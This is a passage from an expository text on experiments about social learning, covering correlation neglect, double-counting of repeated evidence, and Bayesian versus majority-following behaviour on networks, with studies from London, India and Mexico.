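The weight on a person's own signal averages 1, but it differs between two cases. *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2022) uses some of the same data to study the second person in the queue. She weighs her signal correctly when it confirms what she concluded from the first person's statement, but gives it too much weight when it contradicts that conclusion. The paper explains this with a model in which she considers several accounts of the evidence possible and uses her own signal to choose among them. For example, a contradiction may persuade her that the first person was unreliable. A Bayesian would keep all the accounts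 and adjust their probabilities.

### Counting repeated evidence

The London participants did not give early signals extra weight, although later statements repeated them. A person can weight every underlying signal equally without any subtraction, by giving the latest statement a weight of 0.49, the one before it 0.25, the one before that 0.13, and so on.

In other settings, many people do count evidence twice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from the readings of four computers, whose errors were independent. In the main treatment, participants saw computer A's reading directly. Three intermediaries, one for each of the other computers, reported the average of that computer's reading and A's. If A reads 100 and an intermediary reports 80, the other computer must have read 60, so a careful participant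 can recover all four readings and give each a weight of 0.25. Someone who averages the four reported numbers gives A's reading a weight of 0.625.

Enke and Zimmermann measure this neglect on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). Among 47 participants whose reports overlapped, the median was 0.68, which means a weight of about 0.51 on A's reading. Among another 47 whose reports did not overlap, it was 0.05. Higher stakes made little difference, with a median of 0.65 when reports overlapped. When they simplified the task, the median fell to zero. People varied widely in both versions, so a median of zero does not mean everybody corrected for the overlap.

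Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) also found in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* that the difficulty of the correction matters. Each participant had a private number and had to state the sum of that number and the numbers of everyone before her. When people moved one at a time, the right answer was the previous person's total plus one's own number, and about three quarters of participants followed this rule. Angrisani and colleagues note that these participants did not undervalue others' evidence either, and suggest that an easier task leads people to trust that others have done it correctly.

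In another treatment, people moved in groups of four, with everyone in a group moving at once. Someone in the third group sees four totals from the second group, each of which already includes all the first group's numbers. She should add these four totals and subtract the first group's numbers three times. If she adds all eight earlier entries instead, she counts the first group's numbers five times. Participants made some subtraction of this kind in only 16 percent of the cases that called for it. On average, they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else's entries.

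Psychologists have also found mixed results. According to *Social influence and informational independence*, participants in one study gave less weight to opinions that were not independent, but those in another did not.

### Bayesians and majority-followers on a network

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri studied people who guessed repeatedly while watching their neighbours guess. The researchers ran the same game with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017.

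Participants played in groups of seven, and each saw a map of the group's network. A bag held five balls of one colour and two of another, and each person drew one ball at the start. The ball matched the bag's majority colour with probability 5/7, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 0.916. In each later round, people drew no new balls but saw their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again. Games lasted six rounds on average. A villager earned 100 rupees for a correct guess in one randomly chosen round. With the participation fee, this came to just under a day's wage.

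Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared two kinds of player. One follows the majority of the last guesses by herself and her neighbours, a yes-or-no version of DeGroot's averaging. The other is a Bayesian who knows that some people may be majority-followers. Both should follow the majority in the second round, and people in both countries did so about 87 percent of the time. The two kinds of player should behave differently in later rounds, especially in a *clan*, Chandrasekhar and colleagues' term for a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. If three majority-followers are all linked to one another and each has one outside neighbour, a shared mistake will last forever, because at least three of the four guesses each of them considers, including her own, will always be wrong.

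The table covers situations where the two kinds of player should behave differently. In the first two rows, the Bayesian prediction assumes that everyone is Bayesian.

| Behaviour that departs from the Bayesian prediction | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan that agrees on a wrong guess keeps it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
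| A person who could work out the majority of the original draws still changes her guess | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate the share of Bayesians as 0.1 among the villagers (standard error 0.13) and 0.5 among the students (standard error 0.18). When they model each person's decisions instead of the whole network's, the estimates are 0.1 and 0.4. The gap of 0.4 between the main estimates has a standard error of about 0.23, so its size is very uncertain, though the gap has the same direction in all three rows of the table. Besides differing in education, the two groups played the games six years apart and in different countries.

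The estimates also allow for only two kinds of player, apart from random mistakes. A person who reasons correctly about the network but gives others half the weight they deserve, as the London participants did, fits neither. A share of 0.1 therefore means that majority-following describes the villagers much better than full Bayesian reasoning, but a third rule might do better still.

If people do follow the majority, many people in real networks could get stuck on the wrong answer. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first signals that were right 60 percent of the time. On average, roughly 20 to 25 percent of people got stuck, and in the worst village more than 45 percent did.

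### What urns leave out

Participants in an urn experiment know the prior and the accuracy of every signal. They also know that the draws are independent and that everyone wants to guess the same thing. Shoppers deciding on a coffee machine know little of this. If Nadia's own trial is right with probability 0.7 but other people's trials are right with probability only 0.6, she should give each of theirs 0.48 times the weight of her own. That is almost exactly the weight that was a mistake in London, so mistrust may be a sensible habit that people carry into the laboratory.

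In these games, the villagers and students could see their neighbours' guesses but could not ask what those guesses were based on. In ordinary conversation people can ask, which would make it much easier to avoid counting the same evidence twice. But they don't have a map of the network, which would make it harder.

Field data are hard to interpret because researchers can rarely see people's private signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people may also behave alike because they like to conform, care about their reputations or gain more from a choice when others make it too. Researchers can therefore infer little from a run of identical purchases about how much weight the buyers gave to one another's evidence.

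In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave noisy clues to members of a real social network and let them talk freely. The clues travelled no more than two steps from the people who first received them. After allowing for clues that got lost or garbled on the way, they found that the data best fitted a model in which people keep track of where each clue came from and so avoid counting it twice.
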